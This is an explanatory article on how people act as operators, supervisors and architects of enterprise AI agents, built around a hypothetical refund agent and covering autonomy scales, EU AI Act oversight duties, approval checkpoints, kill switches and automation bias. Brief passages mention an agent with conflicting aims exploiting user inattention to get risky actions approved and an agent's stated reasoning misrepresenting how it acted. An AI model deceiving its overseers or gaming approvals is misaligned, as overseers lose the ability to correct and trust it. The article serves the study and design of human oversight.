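# Human roles as operators, supervisors and architects of autonomous AI agents in the enterprise

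## What changes in a person's job when software acts on its own

An AI agent is software that completes assigned tasks by using tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, so those employees' jobs change. An operator gives an agent a task and steers it while it works. A supervisor is responsible for agents that work without step-by-step direction, and monitors them, approves their actions and intervenes when necessary. An architect decides which tasks agents get, what permissions they have, what checks apply and who is alerted when something looks wrong.

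### How an agent works

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s and still have no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes definitions from two large AI developers. OpenAI describes what the customer gets, which is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes how agents work, with language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". How an agent works matters more to the people around it, because that determines where they can step in.

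That mechanism is a loop. Imagine an online retailer that has put an agent on refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The agent then does the following:

1. It reads the situation: the customer's message, the retailer's refund rules and its own standing instructions.
2. It chooses an action, here to look up the order.
3. It calls a tool. A tool is a function in some other piece of software, and the model calls it by producing a short structured request with the function's name and the details it needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software then runs the function.
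4. It reads the result: one kettle, $45, delivered nine days ago.

The agent then repeats the cycle using that result. It might check the customer's photo on the next pass, call the payment tool for $45 on the one after that, and write to the customer on the last before stopping. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. If the order lookup had shown two kettles, the agent might have asked the customer which one was cracked.

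A fixed script, by contrast, applies rules such as "if the order is under 30 days old and under $50, refund it" identically every time. Lassiter and Bent describe an old family of "reactive" agents built this way, which can cope only with situations their designers fully considered in advance. A plain chatbot has the flexibility that the script lacks, but it only produces text. It can explain to the kettle customer how to claim a refund, but a person has to pay it. Someone reading a chatbot's wrong answer may notice the mistake, but when the refund agent makes a mistake, the money has already been paid.

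One benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe scores an agent's response as correct only if the agent picked the right tools and filled in every detail correctly, or used no tool when the task needed none. By that standard, refunding $54 instead of $45 is a failure, and so is issuing a refund to someone who only asked where their parcel was.

Developers increasingly give agents tools that change things rather than only read them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Between January 2025 and February 2026, tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads only loosely indicate what companies run, but a shift this large means many more agents can do what the refund agent does.

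### The clerk, the team lead and the designer

Before the agent arrived, a clerk at the retailer opened each order, read the policy and typed in the refund. In the simplest new arrangement the clerk still takes customers one at a time, but hands each case to the agent and watches it work. The clerk corrects it when it goes astray ("she means the second kettle") and answers an approval prompt, a request that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action, before any money moves. The clerk is the operator. (Some laws and companies use that word for the firm that deploys a system, which is a different thing.)

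Much of the operator's skill is knowing when to take over, which does not come automatically. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when an agent needed a human to step in. Some also hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling".

Suppose the retailer lets the agent settle 600 requests a day with nobody watching. The team lead is responsible for all of them but sees few beyond the cases the agent escalates and whatever sample the lead chooses to open, along with a dashboard. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, that is 12 bad refunds a day. A lead who reads 20 cases at random will find, on average, fewer than one of them, and on about two days in three will find none and may conclude that all is well. Reading more cases helps up to a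 point, but people tend to check less carefully as the number grows. It probably helps more to choose which cases to read, such as large refunds, repeat claimants and the new product line.

The supervisor needs to judge samples and spot patterns, which the clerk could do without. The supervisor also needs to know what a good refund decision looks like, and that knowledge may fade in someone who no longer makes those decisions. The consultancy Deloitte advises executives that supervising automated work differs from doing the underlying task, and that people need enough contact with operations to spot when an agent is wrong.

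The architect, who designs the agent's rules, may never open a case. This person decides that the agent may refund up to $100 by itself but must call a person for larger refunds, for a customer's third claim in three months, or when someone mentions an injury. These rules form a permission policy. If the $100 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow it but may occasionally not. If the architect builds the limit into the payment tool, the tool rejects any larger payment, whatever the model produces. A limit on each payment would still allow two $90 refunds for one $180 coat, so the limit has to apply to the whole order.

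The limits the designer sets also determine everyone else's workload. If the limit is $100 and one request in ten exceeds it, the team lead gets 60 escalations a day from that rule alone. If the designer lowers the limit to $50 and a quarter of requests exceed it, the lead gets 150. Deloitte recommends settling in advance what agents decide alone, what needs approval and what gets escalated, along with the evidence an agent must produce for its decisions. For the retailer, that evidence might be the photo, the order record and the policy clause, saved with the refund. A lead can check a case like that in half a minute, while reconstructing it from logs might take ten minutes.

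In a small shop, one person does all of this. The owner sets the limit on Monday, skims the week's refunds on Friday and in between talks the agent through an awkward case. In a larger company, different people do these things, so a bad refund can end up as nobody's responsibility. *Meet the Agent Manager* (Hultenius, 2026), written from the consultancy Sogeti's point of view, describes an agent approving a refund that breaks a subtle policy. The business side complains, the IT department shrugs and the data scientists dig through logs. At the imagined retailer, the clerk never saw that refund, the team lead's sample missed it, and it was under the designer's limit.

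### Where the role names come from

The oldest terms for these roles predate AI agents by decades. Engineers used "human in the loop" for simulators and control systems that needed a person to complete each cycle. Military writers on drones and autonomous weapons adopted the phrase and added "human on the loop" for someone who watches a machine run by itself and can override it. The clerk at the approval prompt is in the loop and the team lead is on it, although published scales of autonomy put more steps between the two. Neither phrase fits the designer, who does most of their work before the loop starts.

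The newer names for these roles come mostly from vendors. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) defines an "agent boss" as someone who "builds, delegates to, and manages agents to amplify their impact", which combines the architect, operator and supervisor roles. Microsoft, which sells agents, claims in the section heading that every employee becomes an agent boss. But in its own survey of 31,000 workers, only 36% of leaders and 21% of employees expected managing agents to become part of their or their team's work within five years.

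The term "agent manager" reached a wide audience through *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article that uses examples from the software company Salesforce. Srinivasan teaches at Harvard Business School. Wei works at Salesforce, according to *What Is an Agent Manager?*, a blog post endorsing the idea from Beam AI, another agent vendor. Salesforce also promotes its own variant, "Agentic Managers", for people who lead humans and agents together. The trade publication PYMNTS summarises the job described in *Harvard Business Review* as setting performance measures, monitoring outputs, auditing decisions against policy and overseeing retraining when an agent's behaviour drifts. Most of this is supervision, and some is the architect's work.

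The terms still describe work that somebody has to do, and a vendor may well see the need early because its customers run into it. But their use is poor evidence that companies have created the job. Hultenius, who argues for the role, concedes that few companies list "agent manager" as a title and that product leads, operations managers and "curious power users" currently share the duties.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

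Writing about these roles uses the word "trust" frequently, and often for three different things. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, such as the team lead's confidence in the refund agent. Reliance is how the lead acts on the agent's decisions, whether by accepting, checking or overriding them. Trustworthiness is how dependably the agent gets refunds right, which varies with the task. The same agent might be excellent on late parcels and poor on half-used gift cards.

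Trust in an agent and reliance on it can easily differ. A team lead who has little trust in the agent may still rely on it heavily in December, letting everything through because there are 2,000 requests a day and nobody else to handle them. Another lead may trust the agent fully and still check 50 cases a day because the auditors insist. Most commentators worry about high trust and high reliance when the agent's performance justifies neither. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the danger lies in agents that are fast, fluent and useful enough for people to relax their judgment just when they need it.

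Surveys mix the three up, so interpreting a figure requires knowing the question that was asked. In a Microsoft survey, 78% of leaders and 66% of employees agreed with the statement "I trust AI to help me with my most important work tasks". This measures their attitude towards AI in general. Only 45% of employees in the same survey used AI several times a week, so at least a fifth of employees said they trusted AI but did not use it regularly.

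Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a fall from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026. The technology news site VentureBeat, which ran the survey, asked about reliance rather than trust. The 56% were respondents at organisations with autonomous agents who said that they already let certain changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year, so the figure combines present practice with plans. Nineteen points is a large change in company practice for one month, and some of the drop may come from differences between the two groups of respondents. The survey cannot show whether the fall was a good thing, since that depends on how reliable those companies' agents were.

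### How far agents have spread by late 2026

AI is now common in business, but agents are much less common. The UK science and technology department's *AI Adoption Research* (DSIT, 2026), one of the few official counts of agents, drew on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Sixteen percent used some form of AI, and 7% of those used agents, or roughly 1% of all businesses. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that the share using any AI has since doubled to 32%. Internationally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agent deployment in 2025 was in the single digits, in percentage terms, across nearly all business functions.

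More recent official figures suggest that most companies still use AI lightly. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only a tenth of those used it extensively. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms in the New York area used AI by August, but that at the median firm using it, only 17% of workers did. Neither source separates agents from other AI, but both are consistent with a minority of companies running agents at scale. The supervisor's and architect's jobs are probably concentrated in those companies.

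DSIT also found that 84% of businesses using AI had at least some human input or checking of its output, while 2% had none. Most of these businesses were using AI to process or generate text, which a person can read before anything happens. But the retailer's team lead usually reads a case after the agent has paid the refund.

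## What frameworks and laws ask of each role

Researchers, regulators and industry groups have published many documents on how people should oversee automated systems. Some describe ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. Others set out what overseers must be able to do, and a few of these are laws. The documents describe fairly exactly what powers and duties each role would have if everything went to plan, but they are not evidence that oversight works. Even if a law requires that someone be able to stop an agent, that person may notice the problem too late.

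### Scales of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces today's scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for operating undersea vehicles remotely. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The refund clerk who answers approval prompts is at level 5, and the team lead who opens a sample of finished cases is at about level 8.

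Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this in 2000 by separating four things a machine might do: gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. A system can be highly automated in one and barely in another. The refund agent looks up every order by itself, but a person decides on anything over $100. A single number for the whole agent would not show that difference.

Both scales came from work on machines with a fixed job. The same language-model agent can do very different jobs, so it is harder to say in advance which functions it will take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by naming its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. To show how the levels differ,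 the paper describes one hypothetical agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that receives the same request at every level, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

An operator, in Feng and colleagues' narrow sense, plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and offers to complete lines of code. It may propose an action but acts only if the user agrees, so the user controls the whole workflow. Feng and colleagues ask where long-term planning, which belongs to the user, ends and short-term planning begins, and how the agent can tell that a step depends on the user's preferences. At the retailer, looking up an order is plainly the agent's job, but offering a customer a new lid instead of a refund might not be.

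A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and each takes some of the tasks. In the example, the agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data, and the agent asks what to do when it hits a paywall. The user can rewrite anything the agent has produced and take over its work at any moment. The handover is difficult, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when the user takes over and how people can learn to delegate well when they start out unsure of what the agent is good at.

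When the user acts as a consultant, the agent leads. It asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which part of the literature deserves a closer look, and the user can comment, pause the work or request changes. But the user may be unable to edit the output directly or take over, so it matters when the agent asks its questions. Feng and colleagues do not know how an agent should choose when to ask, and they do not settle what it should do when one requested change makes a dozen others necessary.

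The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password, has failed at something or is about to take a consequential action. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval. The agent might ask a consultant what the final report should achieve, whereas it would ask an approver to accept or reject a format it has already picked. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

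An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of agents overseen only by an observer outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for agents in a closed environment, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. They leave open how the switch should work and what monitoring an observer would need to know when to press it. At the retailer, a switch that stops everything would also delay several hundred valid refunds.

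### Who holds each position in a company

The operator and collaborator positions both describe the clerk's job, in which a person works on one task at a time with direct control. The consultant, approver and observer positions describe the supervisor's job. Consultant fits least well, because a consultant may still follow a single task closely, but at that level the agent leads the work and the person can influence it only through requests. The architect is not on the scale because the architect chooses the level.

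The scale also assumes that the user is the one accountable for the work, which is often false in a company. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another agent. At the online retailer, that is the customer with the cracked kettle, and the retailer would not want customers approving their own refunds. Because someone else is accountable for the work, the five positions apply only roughly to supervisors.

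A supervisor can also hold two positions at once. Of the 600 requests that reach the refund agent each day, about 60 exceed the $100 limit, and the team lead acts as an approver for those. The lead is close to an observer for the other 540, but has more power than Feng and colleagues give observers, since the lead can reopen a case or ask the designer to change the rules. Describing the refund agent as "human-approved" would be accurate for only about a tenth of its decisions.

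### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a designer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The designer can require a very capable agent to get approval before each action, or let a much weaker one run unattended if its task is simple enough. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator works through large volumes of sums in the background, with a great deal of autonomy but almost no power to affect anything.

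Feng and colleagues support the claim with argument and illustrations, but ran no experiment. It seems clearly right that an architect can make an agent ask before acting, however capable it is, so a better model is not in itself a reason to raise the refund limit. But capability does limit how much autonomy an architect can sensibly grant. The retailer could let an unreliable agent pay out thousands of dollars unattended, but that would be a bad design decision.

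Measuring an agent's autonomy separately from its capability is harder. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help. If it misses a set pass rate, the user adds approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its designer told it to stop and ask or because it wasn't capable enough to continue. The pass rate doesn't show which, though the user's notes on what help the agent asked for might.

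Such tests would support "autonomy certificates". An outside body would check an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run, given its model, its tools and the setting it works in. A change to any of these could void the certificate. If the retailer gave its refund agent a new tool for issuing store credit, the designer would have to apply again, perhaps through a quicker review for small updates. Companies that change models every few months would have to reapply often.

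Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute turn the five levels into risk tiers that a company can apply by itself. Agents with an operator or collaborator count as low risk, those with a consultant or approver as medium, and those with only an observer as high. The company also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how easily someone can undo its actions and how many people it could harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset a serious risk.

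Under that rule, an agent with any score of 3 is high risk, one whose worst score is 2 is medium, and one with all 1s is low. Liu and colleagues also compute an average, but under their thresholds it can never change the tier. The refund agent would probably be high risk because it executes payments and deals with the public, and lowering its limit from $100 to $50 would not change that. Many ordinary business agents would also be high risk. Each tier has concrete controls, ranging from documentation and audit logs at the bottom, through kill switches in the middle, to third-party validation at the top. But a scheme that puts most agents in one tier does not help an architect decide which of them to worry about first.

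### What each role needs

A person in the right position may still be unable to do the job, so the table lists what each role needs at the retailer. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for what a given agent does.

| Role | Information | Authority to stop or change the agent | Competence | Time | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the clerk) | The case and the agent's next action, before it happens | Correct, refuse or take over this case | Knows the refund rules and where the agent tends to slip | Enough to read each approval prompt | Answers for the cases they approve, and knows who owns the agent |
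| Supervisor (the team lead) | Escalated cases with their evidence, a sample of the rest, complaints and error trends | Pause the agent and reverse its refunds without asking anyone | Can judge a refund decision and spot a pattern of bad ones | Hours set aside for review, in line with the number of escalations | Usually the owner |
| Architect (the designer) | Past errors, the lead's workload, a full list of the agent's tools and permissions | Change limits, remove tools, withdraw the agent | Understands both the refund policy and how software enforces it | Enough to test a change before release and check it afterwards | Answers for the limits, and makes sure the agent has an owner before launch |

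Suppose the retailer starts selling a new line of lamps, and the agent misreads their returns policy and wrongly pays 30 refunds a day at $60 each. A team lead who notices the error and can pause lamp refunds stops the loss that day. But if only the IT department can pause them, and the request takes three days, the retailer loses another $5,400 because the lead has the information and competence to act but not the authority.

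Time is the easiest need to overlook because it depends on someone else's decisions. Checking the lead's 60 daily escalations takes half an hour if the agent saves its evidence with each case and ten hours if it doesn't. The designer decides whether the agent saves it, possibly without ever speaking to the lead.

### The EU's rules and when they apply

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and has the most detailed binding rules on who must oversee AI and how. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, the body "using an AI system under its authority" (as quoted by the German engineering association VDE). A retailer that buys a refund agent is a deployer. Providers and deployers both have human oversight duties, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

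Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. Compliance guides from before July 2026 may still give the old date.

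Which agents count as high-risk depends mainly on what the provider intends them for. The Act lists eight areas, and within each area a closed list of uses. The ones most likely to involve an ordinary company's agents are:

- recruiting and selecting staff, and managing them once hired;
- assessing whether a person is creditworthy;
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance;
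- running critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply.

Handling a shop's refunds is not on the list. The nearest entry covers essential public assistance, which the European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes in terms of benefits and services that authorities grant or withdraw. Most agents that write code, answer customers or reconcile invoices probably fall outside the list too. But if the same retailer used its existing agent to rank job applicants or decide which customers may buy on credit, those uses would be on the list. A deployer that changes an agent's purpose in this way can also take on the provider's heavier duties.

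Adding a person does not change a system's risk classification. In the European Commission's example, software that scores and ranks job candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a main input to the decision. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment, but never for one that profiles people. Under the draft guidelines, an agent that puts CVs into a standard format might be exempt by itself, but if it feeds a second agent that ranks them, the Commission would assess the two as one system.

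Liu and colleagues argue that the Act fails to consider agents because lawmakers finished it before agents became common. That fairly describes the original text, but the draft guidelines partly fill the gap by explicitly mentioning linked agents. They also cover agents that vendors advertise as good for any task. Such an agent counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable and the vendor does not consistently exclude them from its materials, and one line in the terms of service is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, however, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) puts the final version at the end of 2026.

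Two lighter rules still apply to the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots, including the retailer's, have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The second rule applies to every deployer and concerns AI literacy. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. The Act guarantees the team lead in charge of refunds little training beyond that.

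### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is a rule about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and must either build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the overseer must be in a position to do. Suppose the retailer has an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and a recruiter oversees it. The recruiter must be able to:

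1. understand what the agent can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong, such as a week in which nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking;
3. interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 80 means a strong applicant or only a complete form;
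4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the agent at all;
5. intervene, or halt the agent through a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Requiring an agent to stop in a safe state is easier than building one that does. An agent that stops halfway through 200 applications may already have sent 90 rejections, so someone has to work out who received one and whether to withdraw it. The same problem arises when a refund agent stops after making a payment but before recording it.

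Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". Feng and colleagues try to measure autonomy, but the article gives no scale for it, so providers have to decide for themselves how much more oversight an agent needs when it contacts applicants directly than when it only drafts the messages. The article specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

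The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text of the deployer's own duties, of which the following matter most for agents at work. The company must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, and tell other people, including job applicants, when the system helps to make decisions about them.

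These duties cover most of the table above. Monitoring and suspending are the supervisor's work, and the instructions for use limit what the architect may do with the agent. The Act mentions competence and authority but not time, unless time counts as "support", so a company could meet the wording while giving one recruiter 2,000 rankings a day to review. The Act also leaves the company free to organise oversight, so the company need not give each agent a single accountable owner and could divide the job among five people who each assume that another is watching.

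### How agents pause for a person

Singapore's approach is less formal and more specific about agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a model framework for agents from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency responsible for AI guidance. Under the framework, organisations should define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

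The retailer's permission policy already covers most of these, but not irreversibility. The $100 limit is a rough measure of the stakes, and a third claim in three months is a kind of unusual behaviour. The retailer may be able to recover a refund paid to a customer's card, but not one paid to a gift card that the customer spends within the hour, so a designer following the framework might refer gift-card refunds of any amount to the lead.

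In a case study on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the Singapore agency also recommends keeping the kill switch in a part of the system the agent cannot reach. Like the refund limit, a switch built into the payment tool works whatever the model produces. The Consensus also calls for this, and adds that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. A system from IBM, for example, has escalating responses, from slowing the agent's use of its tools to isolating sensitive resources to a permanent shutdown. With responses like these, the lead could block refunds for lamps and still allow them for kettles.

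The Consensus report compares how agent platforms already handle checkpoints. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some tasks altogether. Amazon's tools for building agents can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand the step back to a person, who can change the details before it goes ahead. LangChain, a software framework for agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Bengio and colleagues find that in all of them the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents organised information to a person, and resumes only once an explicit decision is on record.

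The option to edit is valuable because it lets a lead reduce a $180 refund for a coat with a missing button to $30, which is better than approving or rejecting the full amount. A record of the decision lets people check later who approved what and on what information.

The agent's presentation of its plan is the weakest part of the sequence. An agent can explain its plan fluently, but Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research showing that a model's stated reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They describe a proposal that combines a summary of the plan, a record of what each tool received and returned, and a check against the company's rules. For a refund, the lead would see the order record next to the agent's account of it, making a false account easier to catch if the lead compares the two.

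Bengio and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes thousands, and that the quality of approvals falls as prompts multiply. They recommend relaxing the checks as an agent proves reliable. The retailer might approve every refund at first, then only those over $20, and after some months of good results only those over $100. This is sensible, but only if somebody measures the results at each step. The agreement among platforms is also limited evidence for these designs. Several developers reached similar ones, but that does not show how many bad actions they prevented, and many of the report's contributors work for companies that build agents.

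### Do the rules assume too capable an overseer?

All of these documents rely on a person who understands the agent, pays attention and intervenes in time. Critics doubt that such people are common. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is watching the system. The expert adds that people are not always good judges of an AI's decisions, partly because they often cannot see how the system reached them.

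*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems are harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice when they fail. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If the refund agent is wrong in 2% of the 60 cases that reach the lead each day, the lead sees about one error a day and has a reason to keep checking. If a better model is wrong in 0.2%, the lead sees an error about every eight days, after approving about 500 correct refunds in a row.

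According to the post, Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses this. The current text does acknowledge it by naming automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept the agent's ranking at the end of the working week.

The text of the Act supports a partial reply, because it puts the duties on firms. The provider must design a system that people can oversee effectively, and the deployer must choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. If the retailer assigns the ranking agent's oversight to an untrained temp who has no power to stop it, the retailer has breached Article 26, however carefully the temp watches. This gives companies a reason to equip their supervisors properly and makes it harder to blame the person nearest the agent when something goes wrong.

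The reply settles who is responsible, but not whether the overseer will catch the error, which was the critics' question. Neither article requires a firm to find out. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when companies need to document human oversight, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The chart shows who is supposed to be watching. To test whether they would notice an error, a company could slip 50 deliberately wrong cases into the review queue over a month and count how many the reviewers flag.

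## Why human attention limits supervision

People doubted whether overseers would notice errors long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to deal with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this leaves people with the hardest work and takes away the practice they need to do it.

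### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators then get "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", often with little support. At the online retailer, the agent settles claims for late parcels and cracked kettles, while the team lead handles injuries and customers making their third claim in three months. Nearly all the lead's cases are now this hard, whereas a refund clerk used to see a few such cases among dozens of easy ones.

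Skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge points out that a skilled operator who has only been watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. That operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, so needs more skill than usual.

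Knowledge also fades without practice, because people recall best what they use often and learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. The retailer's first team lead was probably once a refund clerk, but the next one may never have decided an ordinary refund request.

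Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Industrial plants also made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

A company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than anyone can follow in real time, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall.

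Bainbridge based the argument on earlier studies and did not run an experiment, and some parts apply to office work better than others. A lead has more time to think about a refund than an operator has to respond to a failing reactor. The half-hour limit may not apply to reading 20 refund cases, because that work is more varied than watching a dial. People lose practice wherever a machine makes the ordinary decisions, so that part of the argument applies most directly.

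### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. They are easy to confuse because all three can lead a person to approve something wrong.

Automation bias, where a reviewer accepts an agent's finished answer instead of checking it, can affect a fresh and skilled reviewer on the first case of the day. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Automation bias probably doesn't explain all of these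 misses. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, so some participants may have checked the code but not known what was wrong.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval prompts. Bengio and colleagues report that the agent makers Anthropic and Perplexity both name it as a core weakness of asking for approval at each action. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

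A high approval rate is similarly ambiguous. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its prompts, but most of those actions may deserve approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), however, only three of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns toolmakers not to assume that users who repeatedly approve an action want it approved automatically in future.

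Tired users may also turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had chosen auto-approve, which lets an agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even careful reading might not have helped.

Loss of skill takes longer, and can happen to someone who never gets tired or trusts the agent too much. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

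Suppose the team lead wrongly approves a $180 refund for a worn coat. If the lead accepted the agent's summary without opening the photo, the likely cause is automation bias, and hiding the agent's recommendation until the lead has decided might help. If the lead would have opened the photo at nine in the morning but not after 55 other cases, the lead needs fewer cases or a break. If the lead opened the photo but could no longer tell wear from a manufacturing fault, neither change would help, but deciding some refunds without the agent each week might.

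### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the current design of agents makes this worse.

They argue that people who use an agent have to do their own work while supervising the agent, which produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. To judge an approval prompt properly, the user has to keep in mind the plan, what the agent has done so far and what could go wrong next. Current interfaces give little help with this, so people assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts often work, so people practise their own judgement less and become worse at spotting the cases where the shortcuts fail.

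Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careless approval even easier. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

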